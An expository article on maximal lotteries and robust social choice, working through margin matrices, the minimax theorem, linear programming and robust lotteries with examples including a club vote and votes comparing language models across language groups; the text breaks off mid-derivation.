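# Choosing a lottery that holds up against every preference matrix in a set: minimax regret and distributionally robust social choice

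## Pairwise votes, lotteries and zero-sum games

Social choice theory studies how a group whose members want different things can reach one decision. A large part of it uses pairwise comparisons, which count how many people prefer one option to another for every pair of options. A chooser who knows all these counts can always pick an option, at random if necessary, so that no rival choice would do better with the voters on average. Distributionally robust social choice deals with the harder case where the chooser knows only a range of possible counts. The chooser can then prepare for the worst case in that range, or try to limit regret, which is the gap between what a choice achieves and the best that was achievable knowing the true counts. The options may be election candidates, places to eat or, in much of the recent work, AI language models on a leaderboard. The mathematics is the same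 in each case, and most of it comes from the theory of two-player games.

### From ballots to a margin matrix

Suppose the 100 members of a sports club vote on what to build next: an athletics track (A), a boathouse (B) or a climbing wall (C). Each member ranks all three, and only three different rankings occur.

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, then B, then C |
| 35 | B, then C, then A |
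| 25 | C, then A, then B |

When the members vote on two options at a time, the groups of 40 and 25 rank the track above the boathouse, so A beats B by 65 votes to 35. The groups of 40 and 35 rank the boathouse above the wall, so B beats C by 75 to 25. But the groups of 35 and 25 rank the wall above the track, so C beats A by 60 to 40. Every member's ranking is consistent, yet the majority preferences form a cycle, called a majority cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the 18th century, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox.

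For two options i and j, the margin M_ij is the share of voters who prefer i to j minus the share who prefer j to i. The margin matrix M is the table of all these margins:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **B** | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The top row shows the track ahead of the boathouse by 0.3 and behind the wall by 0.2. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that M_ij = −M_ji, because the two entries subtract the same two shares in opposite orders, such as 0.65 − 0.35 and 0.35 − 0.65. Each diagonal entry must equal its own negative, so it is zero.

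Papers scale the entries differently. Rivest and Shen (2010), in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, subtract raw vote counts, while Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, subtract vote shares, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1. Shares are better when some pairs have received more votes than others, as happens when each person judges only one pair. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use data of that kind. They divide the difference in votes by the number of comparisons for the pair and enter zero if there are none, so a pair that nobody compared gets the same entry as a tie.

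A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote, so its row in the margin matrix is positive except for the zero on the diagonal. The voters need not be people. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three contestants meet in five sporting events, and each event counts as one voter that ranks them. One contestant finishes ahead of each of the other two in most of the events and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Counting first places or giving points by rank would tie that contestant with another.

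The sports club has no Condorcet winner, which is more unusual in some kinds of vote than in others. There was a Condorcet winner in 536 of the 538 American ranked-choice elections in *BallotRank* (2026) and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. The number of options probably explains part of the difference. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty.

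### Lotteries and expected margins

In a cycle, whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another one. If the club builds the track, 60 of its 100 members would rather have had the wall. One alternative is to leave the decision partly to chance. A lottery p is a probability distribution over the options, written as a list of nonnegative numbers that add up to one. The even lottery for the club is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A lottery may also put all its probability on one option, so definite choices are lotteries too.

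Some towns settle tied elections by lot. Rivest and Shen mention Cave Creek, Arizona, where two city council candidates drew cards in 2009, and Sealy, Texas, where dice decided a council seat in 2010. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig concede that a lottery would be highly controversial for a presidential election. They find it more suitable for groups that make frequent, low-stakes decisions, like coworkers choosing where to eat lunch each day. They also point out that the probabilities in a lottery can instead represent shares of time or of a budget.

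To compare a lottery p with a rival lottery q, draw one option from each and look up the margin between the two. The average over all possible draws is the expected margin:

p'Mq = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j M_ij

The prime only turns p from a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. If p is the even lottery and the rival is the boathouse for certain, the lottery draws A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. A has a margin of 0.3 over the boathouse, B is the boathouse itself and so has a margin of 0, and C has a margin of −0.5. The expected margin is (0.3 + 0 − 0.5)/3, or about −0.067.

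The win rate contains the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the chance that a voter picked at random prefers the option from p to the option from q, where indifference and identical draws count as half a win. Since the two shares behind a margin add up to one, the win rate is

1/2 + 1/2 p'Mq.

An expected margin of −0.067 thus corresponds to a win rate of 46.7%, and an expected margin of zero corresponds to a win rate of 50%.

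The expected margin depends on the size of each majority as well as its direction. If the club's three majorities had been equally large, the even lottery would have tied with every option. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) shows how much the sizes can change the lottery. For a cycle with five voters, a rule that uses only the directions gives each option a third of the probability, while a rule that uses the sizes gives one option three fifths and the others a fifth each.

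### The game between two choosers

*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) describes a two-player zero-sum game as a table of payments. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell. If the number is negative, the row player pays the column player instead. The game is called zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Players may also pick at random, and the probability distribution a player uses is called a mixed strategy. When the table is a margin matrix M, a lottery is a mixed strategy, and p'Mq is the average payment to the row player when the row player uses lottery p and the column player uses lottery q.

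In Rivest and Shen's game, the players are two voting systems, not the voters. Each system takes the same ballots and names a winner, and the system whose winner more voters prefer scores the difference in votes. Rivest and Shen use the game to compare choices, without assuming anything about how people vote or whether they vote strategically.

Suppose the row player must announce a definite option before the column player chooses. If the row player announces the track, the column player answers with the wall, and the row player loses 0.2. The column player answers the boathouse with the track, for a loss of 0.3, and the wall with the boathouse, for a loss of 0.5. The row player therefore does best to announce the track and lose 0.2. If the column player must announce first, the row player gains 0.2 by the same reasoning, so going second is an advantage.

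John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the advantage disappears once both players may use mixed strategies. This is the minimax theorem:

max_p min_q p'Mq = min_q max_p p'Mq

On the left-hand side, the row player announces p first, and the column player replies with the q that is worst for the row player. On the right-hand side, the column player announces q first. (Announcing a mixed strategy reveals the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.) The two sides are equal, and their common value is the value of the game.

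For a margin matrix the value is always zero. The player who replies can copy the other player's lottery, and the expected margin of a lottery against itself is zero because, for every pair of options, the terms p_i p_j M_ij and p_j p_i M_ji in p'Mp cancel. So the left-hand side is at most zero and the right-hand side is at least zero, and since they are equal, both are zero. Some lottery therefore always has an expected margin of at least zero against every rival, even when the majorities form a cycle. Such a lottery is called a maximal lottery, and for the sports club it is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

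To confirm this one would seem to need a comparison with every possible rival lottery, of which there are infinitely many. Three comparisons are enough:

- against A: 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0
- against B: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0
- against C: 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0

Once p is fixed, its expected margin against a mixture q is just the average of its expected margins against the single options, with the probabilities in q as weights. An average is never lower than the lowest number that goes into it. The most damaging rival can therefore always be a single option:

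min_q p'Mq = min_j (p'M)_j

where (p'M)_j is the expected margin of p against option j. The even lottery scores about −0.033 against the track, −0.067 against the boathouse and 0.1 against the wall. Its worst rival is the boathouse for certain, and a rival who mixed in either of the other options would do less damage. Only the player who replies can manage without mixing. The player who goes first, as the track's loss of 0.2 showed, may need it.

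### Linear programs

Because a handful of single options stands in for all possible rivals, the search for a good lottery becomes a linear program. That is the problem of making some quantity as large or as small as possible while the unknowns satisfy a list of equations and inequalities, all of them linear: one may multiply the unknowns by constants and add them up, but never multiply them by one another. In the club's case the unknowns are the three probabilities and a guaranteed margin t. The task is to make t as large as possible subject to

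- −0.3 p_B + 0.2 p_C ≥ t
- 0.3 p_A − 0.5 p_C ≥ t
- −0.2 p_A + 0.5 p_B ≥ t
- p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, with no probability below zero.

Each of the first three lines is the expected margin against one rival option. Efficient algorithms exist for linear programs, so the method remains practical with far more than three options.

The answer here is t = 0. To prove that no lottery does better, we can multiply the first three lines by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and add them. Everything on the left cancels, which leaves 0 ≥ t. The three multipliers are the mixed strategy with which the column player keeps the row player's expected payoff at or below zero. More generally, every linear program that maximises has a dual that minimises, and if both have solutions that satisfy their constraints, their best values are equal. The column player's problem is the dual of the row player's, so the minimax theorem follows.

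Von Stengel recounts that George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, and that von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem is harder than the reverse, and Dantzig's 1951 proof works only under an extra assumption. Choosing lotteries requires only the easier direction, from duality to the minimax theorem.

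### When the matrix is uncertain

So far the chooser has known M, but real data seldom provide a single known matrix. On the website LMArena, visitors type in a prompt, see the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. Khalaf and colleagues sorted 37,109 of these votes from 2025 by the language of the prompt. People who wrote in English preferred the model Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while people who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each group has its own margin matrix. Combining these into a single matrix for everybody means averaging them with weights w_k, the share given to each group, and the result depends on those weights.

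There can also be too few comparisons. The same two models received only five votes from people writing in Chinese, so switching one vote from one model to the other would move the margin by 0.4.

Finally, the electorate may change after the count. English accounted for about 71% of the votes in the sample, but that share may differ among future users, and a small shift can change the result. Khalaf and colleagues give an invented example with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, each time by a margin of 0.6. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 by 0.6, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by 0.6. If α is the share of English speakers, the average margin of model 1 over model 3 is 1.2α − 0.6, so model 1 is the Condorcet winner when English speakers make up 51% of users, but there is a majority cycle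 when they make up 49%.

The ambiguity set is the set of margin matrices that the chooser treats as possible. It might contain the matrices of the language groups that disagree, along with their averages, or every matrix that is still plausible after five votes on a pair, or every matrix that a future mix of users might produce. The chooser must pick one lottery without knowing which matrix in the set is the true one.

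A lottery that ties with or beats every rival under one matrix may lose heavily under another. The chooser could treat the average of the matrices as the true matrix, pick the lottery with the best worst-case result (the robust lottery), or pick the one that minimizes the maximum regret. These approaches can lead to three different lotteries, so the chooser has to decide which approach to use.

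## The case for one pooled matrix: the maximal lottery

The simplest way to handle several possible margin matrices is to average them into one and use the maximal lottery for the average. The case for doing this starts from a line of arithmetic. Suppose the voters fall into groups, where group k has the margin matrix M^(k) and makes up a share w_k of the electorate. Then for any lottery p and any rival q,

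Σ_k w_k p'M^(k)q = p'(Σ_k w_k M^(k))q

The left-hand side averages p's expected margins against q over the groups, and the right-hand side is p's expected margin against q under the pooled matrix. So the pooled matrix is enough to determine how p would do against q among all voters, counting each voter once. A chooser who gives group k more weight than w_k counts its members more heavily than other voters.

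The same equation applies when the chooser does not know which matrix is true. If the chooser assigns probability w_k to M^(k), the pooled expected margin is the margin to expect from p against q. This assumes that the rival q is the same whichever matrix is true. If q could depend on the true matrix, p might do worse, and the worst-case approach allows for that.

### Where the rule comes from

A maximal lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against every rival lottery. No lottery can guarantee more, because the expected margin between two identical lotteries is zero.

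The French mathematician Germain Kreweras described the idea in a 1965 paper. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at it independently and gave axioms for social preferences among lotteries that justify it. Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries by political scientists (1992), economists (1993), mathematicians (1995) and computer scientists (Rivest and Shen, 2010). Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, reached the same rule when they needed a definition of "best" for search engines that learn from users' choices between results. They called their solution a von Neumann winner.

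The versions differ only in how they treat the size of a majority. Kreweras and several later authors kept only the sign of each margin, so a majority of 51% counted as much as one of 90%. Fishburn allowed this version, the one with full margins, and others in between. The case for pooling depends on the full margins, for a reason given below.

### What the rule guarantees

If some option beats every other, the maximal lottery picks it for certain. That option has a nonnegative expected margin against every rival, and any lottery that puts probability elsewhere has a negative expected margin against it. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, gives an example with five voters. Three rank a first, b second and c third, and two rank b first, c second and a third. Option a beats both others by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery picks it for certain. Borda's rule, which here gives two points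 for a first place and one for a second, elects b by seven points to six. Random dictatorship picks a voter at random and takes that voter's favorite, so b wins two times in five.

This can be hard on minorities. In an example from *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), one option gets all the probability although 300 of the 900 voters rank it last. Random dictatorship would give those 300 voters their favorite a third of the time. Brandt grants that this may be very desirable in some settings, but points out that it lowers the chance of satisfying the average voter. If two of three voters prefer a to b, choosing a satisfies the average voter with probability 2/3, while a lottery in proportion to the votes does so with probability 5/9. That is a good argument for anyone who already accepts maximizing the average as the goal, but a member of the outvoted third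 may not.

Adding copies of an option does not change the other options' probabilities either. Suppose the sports club splits its climbing wall proposal into an indoor wall and an outdoor wall, and every member ranks the two next to each other. Before the split, the maximal lottery gave the track 0.5, the boathouse 0.2 and the climbing wall 0.3. The track and the boathouse keep their probabilities, and the two walls share the 0.3 in the proportions that a maximal lottery between just the two of them would give. If most members prefer the outdoor wall, it gets the whole 0.3. Brandl and colleagues call this property composition-consistency.

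Many leaderboards have no such protection. The Elo system gives each player one rating and predicts results from the differences between ratings. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with three agents in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time. A developer who enters many near-duplicates of one model can therefore distort the comparison between two others.

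The property that bears most directly on pooling concerns merged electorates. If p'Mq and p'Nq are both at least zero for every q, then so is any weighted average of the two. So when two electorates have a maximal lottery in common, it is still maximal after they merge, whatever their sizes. Suppose a second branch of the sports club has the same majority cycle with every margin half as large. Both branches arrive at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and so does the club as a whole. An organizer therefore cannot overturn an agreed result by redrawing the branches. (Robust lotteries lack this property in general.)

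As Brandl and colleagues recount, Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule without chance can always elect the Condorcet winner and also respect agreement between merged electorates. Brandl and colleagues proved that no such rule can combine the merging property with composition-consistency. If lotteries are allowed, only the rule that returns all maximal lotteries has both the merging property and composition-consistency. This theorem, published in *Econometrica* in 2016, also requires some background conditions, for example that a unanimous vote between two options decides the outcome and that ties between lotteries are rare.

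The proof first shows that the two properties force majority rule when there are only two options. It then supposes that some rule with both properties returns a lottery that is not maximal, and constructs a whole region of electorates in which this rule must return two tied lotteries, one that picks a Condorcet winner for certain and one that is even over several options. The background conditions don't allow ties across a whole region, so no such rule exists.

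Full margins matter here because merging averages them. A variant that cubes every margin before solving the game still handles copies correctly, but it does not respect merging in general, since the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes.

Other comparisons favor the rule too. Of the nine voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues compare, only maximal lotteries elect Condorcet winners, ignore copies and respect merging. Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* compares maximal lotteries with five common methods on eleven voting paradoxes listed by the political scientist Dan Felsenthal. Instant-runoff voting is subject to seven of them, the Schulze method (which Wikipedia and Debian use) to four and Borda's rule to three. Maximal lotteries avoid all eleven, with a reservation about one.

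That one concerns additional support, and a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.2, so that the maximal lottery gives each option a third. Now suppose A's margin over B rises to 0.6 while the other margins stay the same. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the new lottery over A, B and C is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). A's probability has fallen even though A gained votes, because the gain lowered the probability of B, the option that beats C. A has at least not lost probability relative to B, the option it gained votes against.

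Maximal lotteries also sometimes let voters gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only rule that prevents this for every attitude to risk and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other. Maximal lotteries meet only the second requirement. Still, no voter can manipulate them when there is a Condorcet winner, and political elections nearly always have one.

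A deeper objection is that people may not judge a mixture by averaging over its parts. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, imagine two driving policies for an autonomous car, one comfortable and one fast. 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, so it is the maximal lottery. But a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either one, because the mixture is acceptable in both comfort and speed. No expected margin can represent this preference. Bhatia and colleagues therefore keep a separate matrix for each criterion, and prove that in some cases no weighted average of the matrices yields the policy their method selects.

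How much this objection matters depends on what the lottery is for. A passenger who experiences the whole mixture can reasonably judge it as a whole. If the club draws once and builds the result, each member compares one building with another, so the average is the right count. The objection also applies to any other method that scores lotteries by expected margins, including the worst-case approach.

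### The bipartisan set

Some users want a list of the best options rather than a lottery. They can use the bipartisan set, which contains every option that has positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. The maximal lottery is usually unique, and always is when an odd number of voters rank the options without ties. Khalaf and colleagues describe the set as a natural "top tier" for a leaderboard.

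Maximal lotteries tend to give positive probability to only a few options. Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million preference matrices from simulated comparisons between 136 ways of ranking search results. No maximal lottery used more than five of them, and the vast majority used one or three. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations of elections with up to 30 options in which maximal lotteries used fewer than four on average.

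The maximal lottery can give no probability to an option that does well by other standards. In a five-option example by Dudík and colleagues, the fourth option beats three of the others, the most of any option, and also wins under Borda's rule. Yet the maximal lottery divides the probability evenly among the first three options. One of them beats the fourth by 0.5 and the other two lose to it by 0.2 each, so the lottery beats it by about 0.03 on average.

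### Two groups and one weight

Pooling causes no trouble when the groups agree on a lottery. Khalaf and colleagues' example of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users shows what happens when the groups disagree. EN and ES are the two groups' margin matrices, and α is the weight on EN.

| Margin | EN | ES | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 over model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
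| Model 1 over model 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6(2α − 1) |

(No group of people with consistent rankings could produce ES. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the three margins can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.8. Halving every number in the table would fix this without changing any of the lotteries.)

If α is above 1/2, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery is (1, 0, 0). If α is below 1/2, the majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery has to break even against each of the three models:

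- against model 1: −0.6 p_2 + 0.6(1 − 2α) p_3 = 0
- against model 2: 0.6 p_1 − 0.6 p_3 = 0
- against model 3: −0.6(1 − 2α) p_1 + 0.6 p_2 = 0

The middle equation gives p_1 = p_3, and either of the others then gives p_2 = (1 − 2α) p_1. Since the probabilities add up to one,

p = (1, 1 − 2α, 1)/(3 − 2α)

When α = 0, so that only Spanish speakers count, this is the even lottery. As α rises toward 1/2, the probability of choosing model 2 falls toward 0 and the lottery approaches (1/2, 0, 1/2).

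| α | Margin of model 1 over model 3 | Maximal lottery | Bipartisan set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.2 | −0.36 | (0.385, 0.231, 0.385) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.4 | −0.12 | (0.455, 0.091, 0.455) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.49 | −0.012 | (0.495, 0.010, 0.495) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | (p_1, 0, 1 − p_1) for any p_1 ≥ 1/2 | 1, 3 |
| 0.51 | 0.012 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The lottery jumps between α = 0.49 and α = 0.51. Model 3's probability falls from almost half to zero, and the top tier shrinks from three models to one, although only one margin changes, by 0.024. At exactly α = 1/2, every lottery between the two sides of the jump is maximal.

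Model 3 gets a share just below 1/2, even though both groups prefer model 2 to it by a wide margin, because it is the only model that beats model 1. Its win is narrow, but a lottery that always chose model 1 would still lose to it. An equal mix of models 1 and 3 ties with model 2, which loses to model 1 by as much as it beats model 3. Adding a small probability of choosing model 2 then offsets model 3's narrow advantage over model 1.

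Khalaf and colleagues abandon the pooled matrix because of this sensitivity. The weights depend on who happened to vote, and a small error in them can completely change the recommendation.

### The lottery jumps but the loss is small

Defenders of pooling can answer that a jump in the lottery does harm only if the wrong lottery performs badly. Near the jump it does not. Write v(p, M) for the lowest expected margin of p against any rival under M, and suppose that no entry of M differs from the corresponding entry of another matrix N by more than ε. For any rival q,

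|p'Mq − p'Nq| ≤ Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j |M_ij − N_ij| ≤ ε

because the weights p_i q_j add up to one. Now let q be the worst rival for p under N. Under M, the expected margin of p against this same q is at most v(p, N) + ε, and the worst rival under M can only push it lower, so v(p, M) ≤ v(p, N) + ε. Swapping M and N gives the reverse inequality. The value of a lottery therefore changes by at most the largest change in any entry of the matrix. In particular, a maximal lottery for N, whose value there is zero, loses at most ε to any rival under M.

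Suppose the chooser expects English speakers to make up half of the users and picks (1, 0, 0), but the true share is 0.4. The maximal lottery for that share is very different, (0.455, 0.091, 0.455). Yet (1, 0, 0) still ties with model 1, beats model 2 by 0.6 and loses to model 3 by 0.12, which is a 44% win rate against model 3. The two pooled matrices differ by 0.12 in one entry, so this is the largest loss the bound permits. The loss is smaller when the true share is closer to the jump. At 0.49, the same choice loses to model 3 by 0.012, a win rate of 49.4%. Using the lottery for 0.49 when the true share is 0.51 also loses by about 0.012.

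Dudík and colleagues proved much the same thing for matrices estimated from data. Their learner compares a large collection of policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. It tests randomly chosen pairs of actions on users and estimates every policy's margin over every other. If each estimate is within ε of the true margin, the best lottery for the estimated matrix loses by at most 2ε under the true matrix.

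The factor of two is needed because their estimated matrix may not be skew-symmetric, so the value of the estimated game can be as low as −ε. With a proper margin matrix the value is zero and one ε is enough. The error they derive is proportional to K and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so four times as many tests halve it. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, which makes very large collections manageable. Bhatia and colleagues criticize the expected margin on other grounds but accept that the lottery can change substantially while its payoff stays close.

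This reply is strong when the lottery is a means to good results, as when a company sends each user's question to a model drawn from the lottery. It is weaker for a leaderboard that publishes the bipartisan set. There, a shift of two percentage points in who voted changes whether readers see one top model or three, and the small change in expected margins won't matter to a developer whose model drops off the list.

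The bound is also looser when there are few votes. One pair of LMArena models has only five Chinese-language votes, so switching one vote can move that pair's entry by 0.4. The bound then allows a loss of 0.4, which is a win rate of 30%.

The most important limit of the bound is that it applies only to the electorate as a whole, and only while the true weights stay close to the assumed ones. At α = 0.51, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 in the pooled matrix, but among Spanish speakers alone it loses by 0.6, with four out of five preferring model 3. The bound allows a loss of that size because the pooled and Spanish-speaker matrices differ by 0.612 in that entry.

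## The case for guarding against the worst matrix: the robust lottery

A maximal lottery for the pooled matrix can lose heavily among Spanish speakers. A chooser who finds that unacceptable, or who doubts the group weights, can keep the groups' matrices separate and judge each lottery by its worst result across them. Khalaf and colleagues developed this approach for maximal lotteries in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, that year.

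The robust value of a lottery p is its lowest expected margin over every matrix M in the ambiguity set and every rival q:

V(p) = min_M min_q p'Mq

One can picture an adversary who sees the lottery and then picks the matrix and the rival. A robust lottery is any lottery with the highest robust value, which is called the robust game value. If the set contains only one matrix, the robust lotteries are its maximal lotteries.

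As before, the worst rival can always be a single option. The worst matrix can likewise always be one of the groups' own matrices, because against a fixed rival, the expected margin under a weighted average of EN and ES is the same weighted average of the expected margins under each, so it cannot be lower than both. V(p) is therefore the same whether the set contains just EN and ES or all their weighted averages too.

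### Two possible matrices

Suppose the chooser knows only that the true matrix is EN, ES or some average of them. Four lotteries compare as follows.

| Lottery | Lowest margin under EN | Lowest margin under ES | Robust value | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 20% |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 30% |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 35% |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 40% |

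The first two lotteries are the maximal lotteries for EN and ES, so each is perfect under one matrix and poor under the other. The lottery (1/2, 0, 1/2) is maximal when the two groups are equally large. The robust lottery is (2/3, 1/3, 0), which guarantees a win rate of 40%.

The lottery gives model 2 a third of the probability, even though both groups prefer model 1 to it by 0.6, because model 2 protects against model 3. Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1, but both groups prefer model 2 to model 3 by 0.6. Suppose the chooser gives model 2 a probability of x and model 1 the rest. The lottery then loses to model 1 by 0.6x in both groups. Against model 3, its margin among Spanish speakers is −0.6(1 − x) + 0.6x, or 1.2x − 0.6. Raising x makes the first loss larger and the second smaller. They are equal at x = 1/3, where both are 0.2.

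Including model 3 in the lottery would protect less well against the worst matrix. It would weaken the lottery just as much when English speakers compare it with model 1, but model 3 only ties when compared with itself.

To prove that no other lottery guarantees more, let the adversary use EN with rival model 1 two thirds of the time, and ES with rival model 3 the other third.

| Chooser's model | EN, rival model 1 | ES, rival model 3 | Weighted average |
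|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

No model averages better than −0.2 against this mixture, so no lottery does either. A lottery that averages −0.2 or less over the two columns must score −0.2 or less in at least one of them. The robust game value is therefore exactly −0.2. (Halving every margin, so that consistent rankings could produce ES, leaves the lottery unchanged and raises its guarantee to 45%.)

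### Why the value falls below zero

With a known matrix, the value is zero because either player can copy the other's lottery and tie. Copying no longer guarantees a tie when the other player also controls the matrix. The adversary in the table uses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 3 one third of the time. A chooser who copies those probabilities averages 2/3 × (−0.2) + 1/3 × (−0.4), or about −0.27.

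The copy loses because the adversary pairs each rival with the matrix that favors it, model 1 with the English speakers' matrix and model 3 with the Spanish speakers'. If the adversary had to draw the matrix and the rival independently, the chooser would in effect face a pooled matrix with two thirds English speakers. Model 1 is the Condorcet winner in that matrix, so the chooser could pick it without losing to any rival.

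The game value is never positive, since the adversary can use p itself as the rival and p'Mp = 0 under every matrix. It is zero exactly when some lottery is maximal for every matrix in the set. If V(p) = 0, then p'Mq is at least zero for every M and q, so p is by definition maximal for every M. Conversely, a lottery that is maximal for every matrix never has a negative expected margin, so its robust value is zero.

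The two branches of the sports club share a maximal lottery, so the club loses nothing by not knowing which branch's matrix is the true one. EN and ES have no maximal lottery in common, and the value is below zero. A similar idea for games with uncertain payoffs is the ex post equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the true payoffs are. Guo, Curmei and colleagues (2020) show in *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* that linear programming can find one efficiently in a class of zero-sum games with many players.

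### When every matrix is possible

Adding matrices to the set gives the adversary more choice, so it can only lower the robust value. The lowest game value therefore comes from total ignorance, where the set contains every margin matrix for the m options. Against rival j, the worst matrix is one in which everybody prefers j to everything else. The lottery then loses by 1 unless it happens to draw j, so its expected margin is −(1 − p_j). The adversary picks the option with the smallest probability, and

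V(p) = −(1 − min_j p_j)

The smallest of m probabilities is at most 1/m, and it equals 1/m only if they are all equal. So the even lottery is the only robust lottery, with a value of −(1 − 1/m) and a guaranteed win rate of 1/(2m). That win rate is about 17% for three options and 2.2% for the 23 models that Khalaf and colleagues compare on LMArena. Allowing only matrices that consistent voters could produce does not raise the guarantee, because voters who all rank j first are consistent.

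The even lottery is a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing, but the scores of the other lotteries are less informative, because any lottery that leaves out an option scores −1, the lowest possible score. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a related worry about training language models. An adversary who selects both the criterion and the competitor may make every model look bad, even when some are clearly better. They therefore penalize the adversary for choosing competitors far from a reference model.

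Worst-case reasoning about votes does not always lead to an even lottery. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, study yes-or-no votes by people whose future preferences are uncertain. They call a voting rule robust if, under every probability distribution considered possible, at least one voter gets the preferred outcome more than half the time. If a rule is not robust, then under at least one of those distributions it is no better for any voter than the rule that always does the opposite. When every distribution is possible, the robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules that never tie, which include simple majority rule when the number of voters is odd.

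With two options, by contrast, the even lottery guarantees a win rate of only 25%. A voting rule can respond to the votes, but whoever picks a robust lottery must do so before learning the matrix. Nakada and colleagues also require less of a rule, which only has to pass their test and need not have the best worst case.

### Robust games and the Blackwell winner

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced robust games in 2006. Each player knows only a set of possible payoffs and judges every strategy by its worst payoff in that set. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) explains that a robust game is equivalent to an ordinary game with these worst-case payoffs.

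If both players are pessimistic, the game may stop being zero-sum. Suppose one player holds model 1 and the other holds model 3. The first fears Spanish speakers and the second fears English speakers, so both expect to lose 0.6. In the robust lottery problem, only the chooser is pessimistic, so Khalaf and colleagues consider it closer to a robust Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds.

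The value depends on the order of moves. If the rival lottery comes first, the chooser replies, and the adversary picks the matrix last, then the chooser can copy the rival and tie under every matrix, so the value is 0. In the EN and ES example, the value is −0.2 when the chooser has to go first. Zhang and colleagues point out that von Neumann's minimax theorem fails in this way when there are several criteria, and they credit the observation to David Blackwell, who published it in 1956.

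The equality holds again if the adversary can choose a different matrix for each rival option, as in the proof that −0.2 is the best guarantee. Each pair of a matrix and a rival is then one column of an ordinary game with three rows and six columns. Jeyakumar, Li and Lee (2011) proved a robust version of the minimax theorem for several kinds of bounded uncertainty, including one that varies independently in each column of the payoff matrix. Uncertainty about a margin matrix is not of that kind, because M_13 = −M_31, so a change in one column forces a change in another.

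Blackwell studied games whose payoffs are lists of numbers, where a player tries to get the whole list into a target set. Bhatia and colleagues applied this to their separate matrices for each criterion, so comparing p with q gives a list of win rates. The Blackwell winner is the lottery that minimizes the largest distance any rival can cause between its list of win rates and the target set. In their driving example, one target is a win rate of at least 40% on both comfort and speed. Another requires at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%, so a good score on one criterion can make up for a weaker score on the other.

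With one particular target, the Blackwell winner is the same as the robust lottery. Treat k groups as k criteria, with matrices M^(1) to M^(k), and let the target be a win rate of at least one half in every group, written [1/2, 1]^k. Measure distance by the largest shortfall in any group, which is the maximum norm. The win rate in group i is 1/2 + 1/2 p'M^(i)q, so the group's shortfall is −1/2 p'M^(i)q if that is positive and zero otherwise. The largest distance that any rival can cause is then

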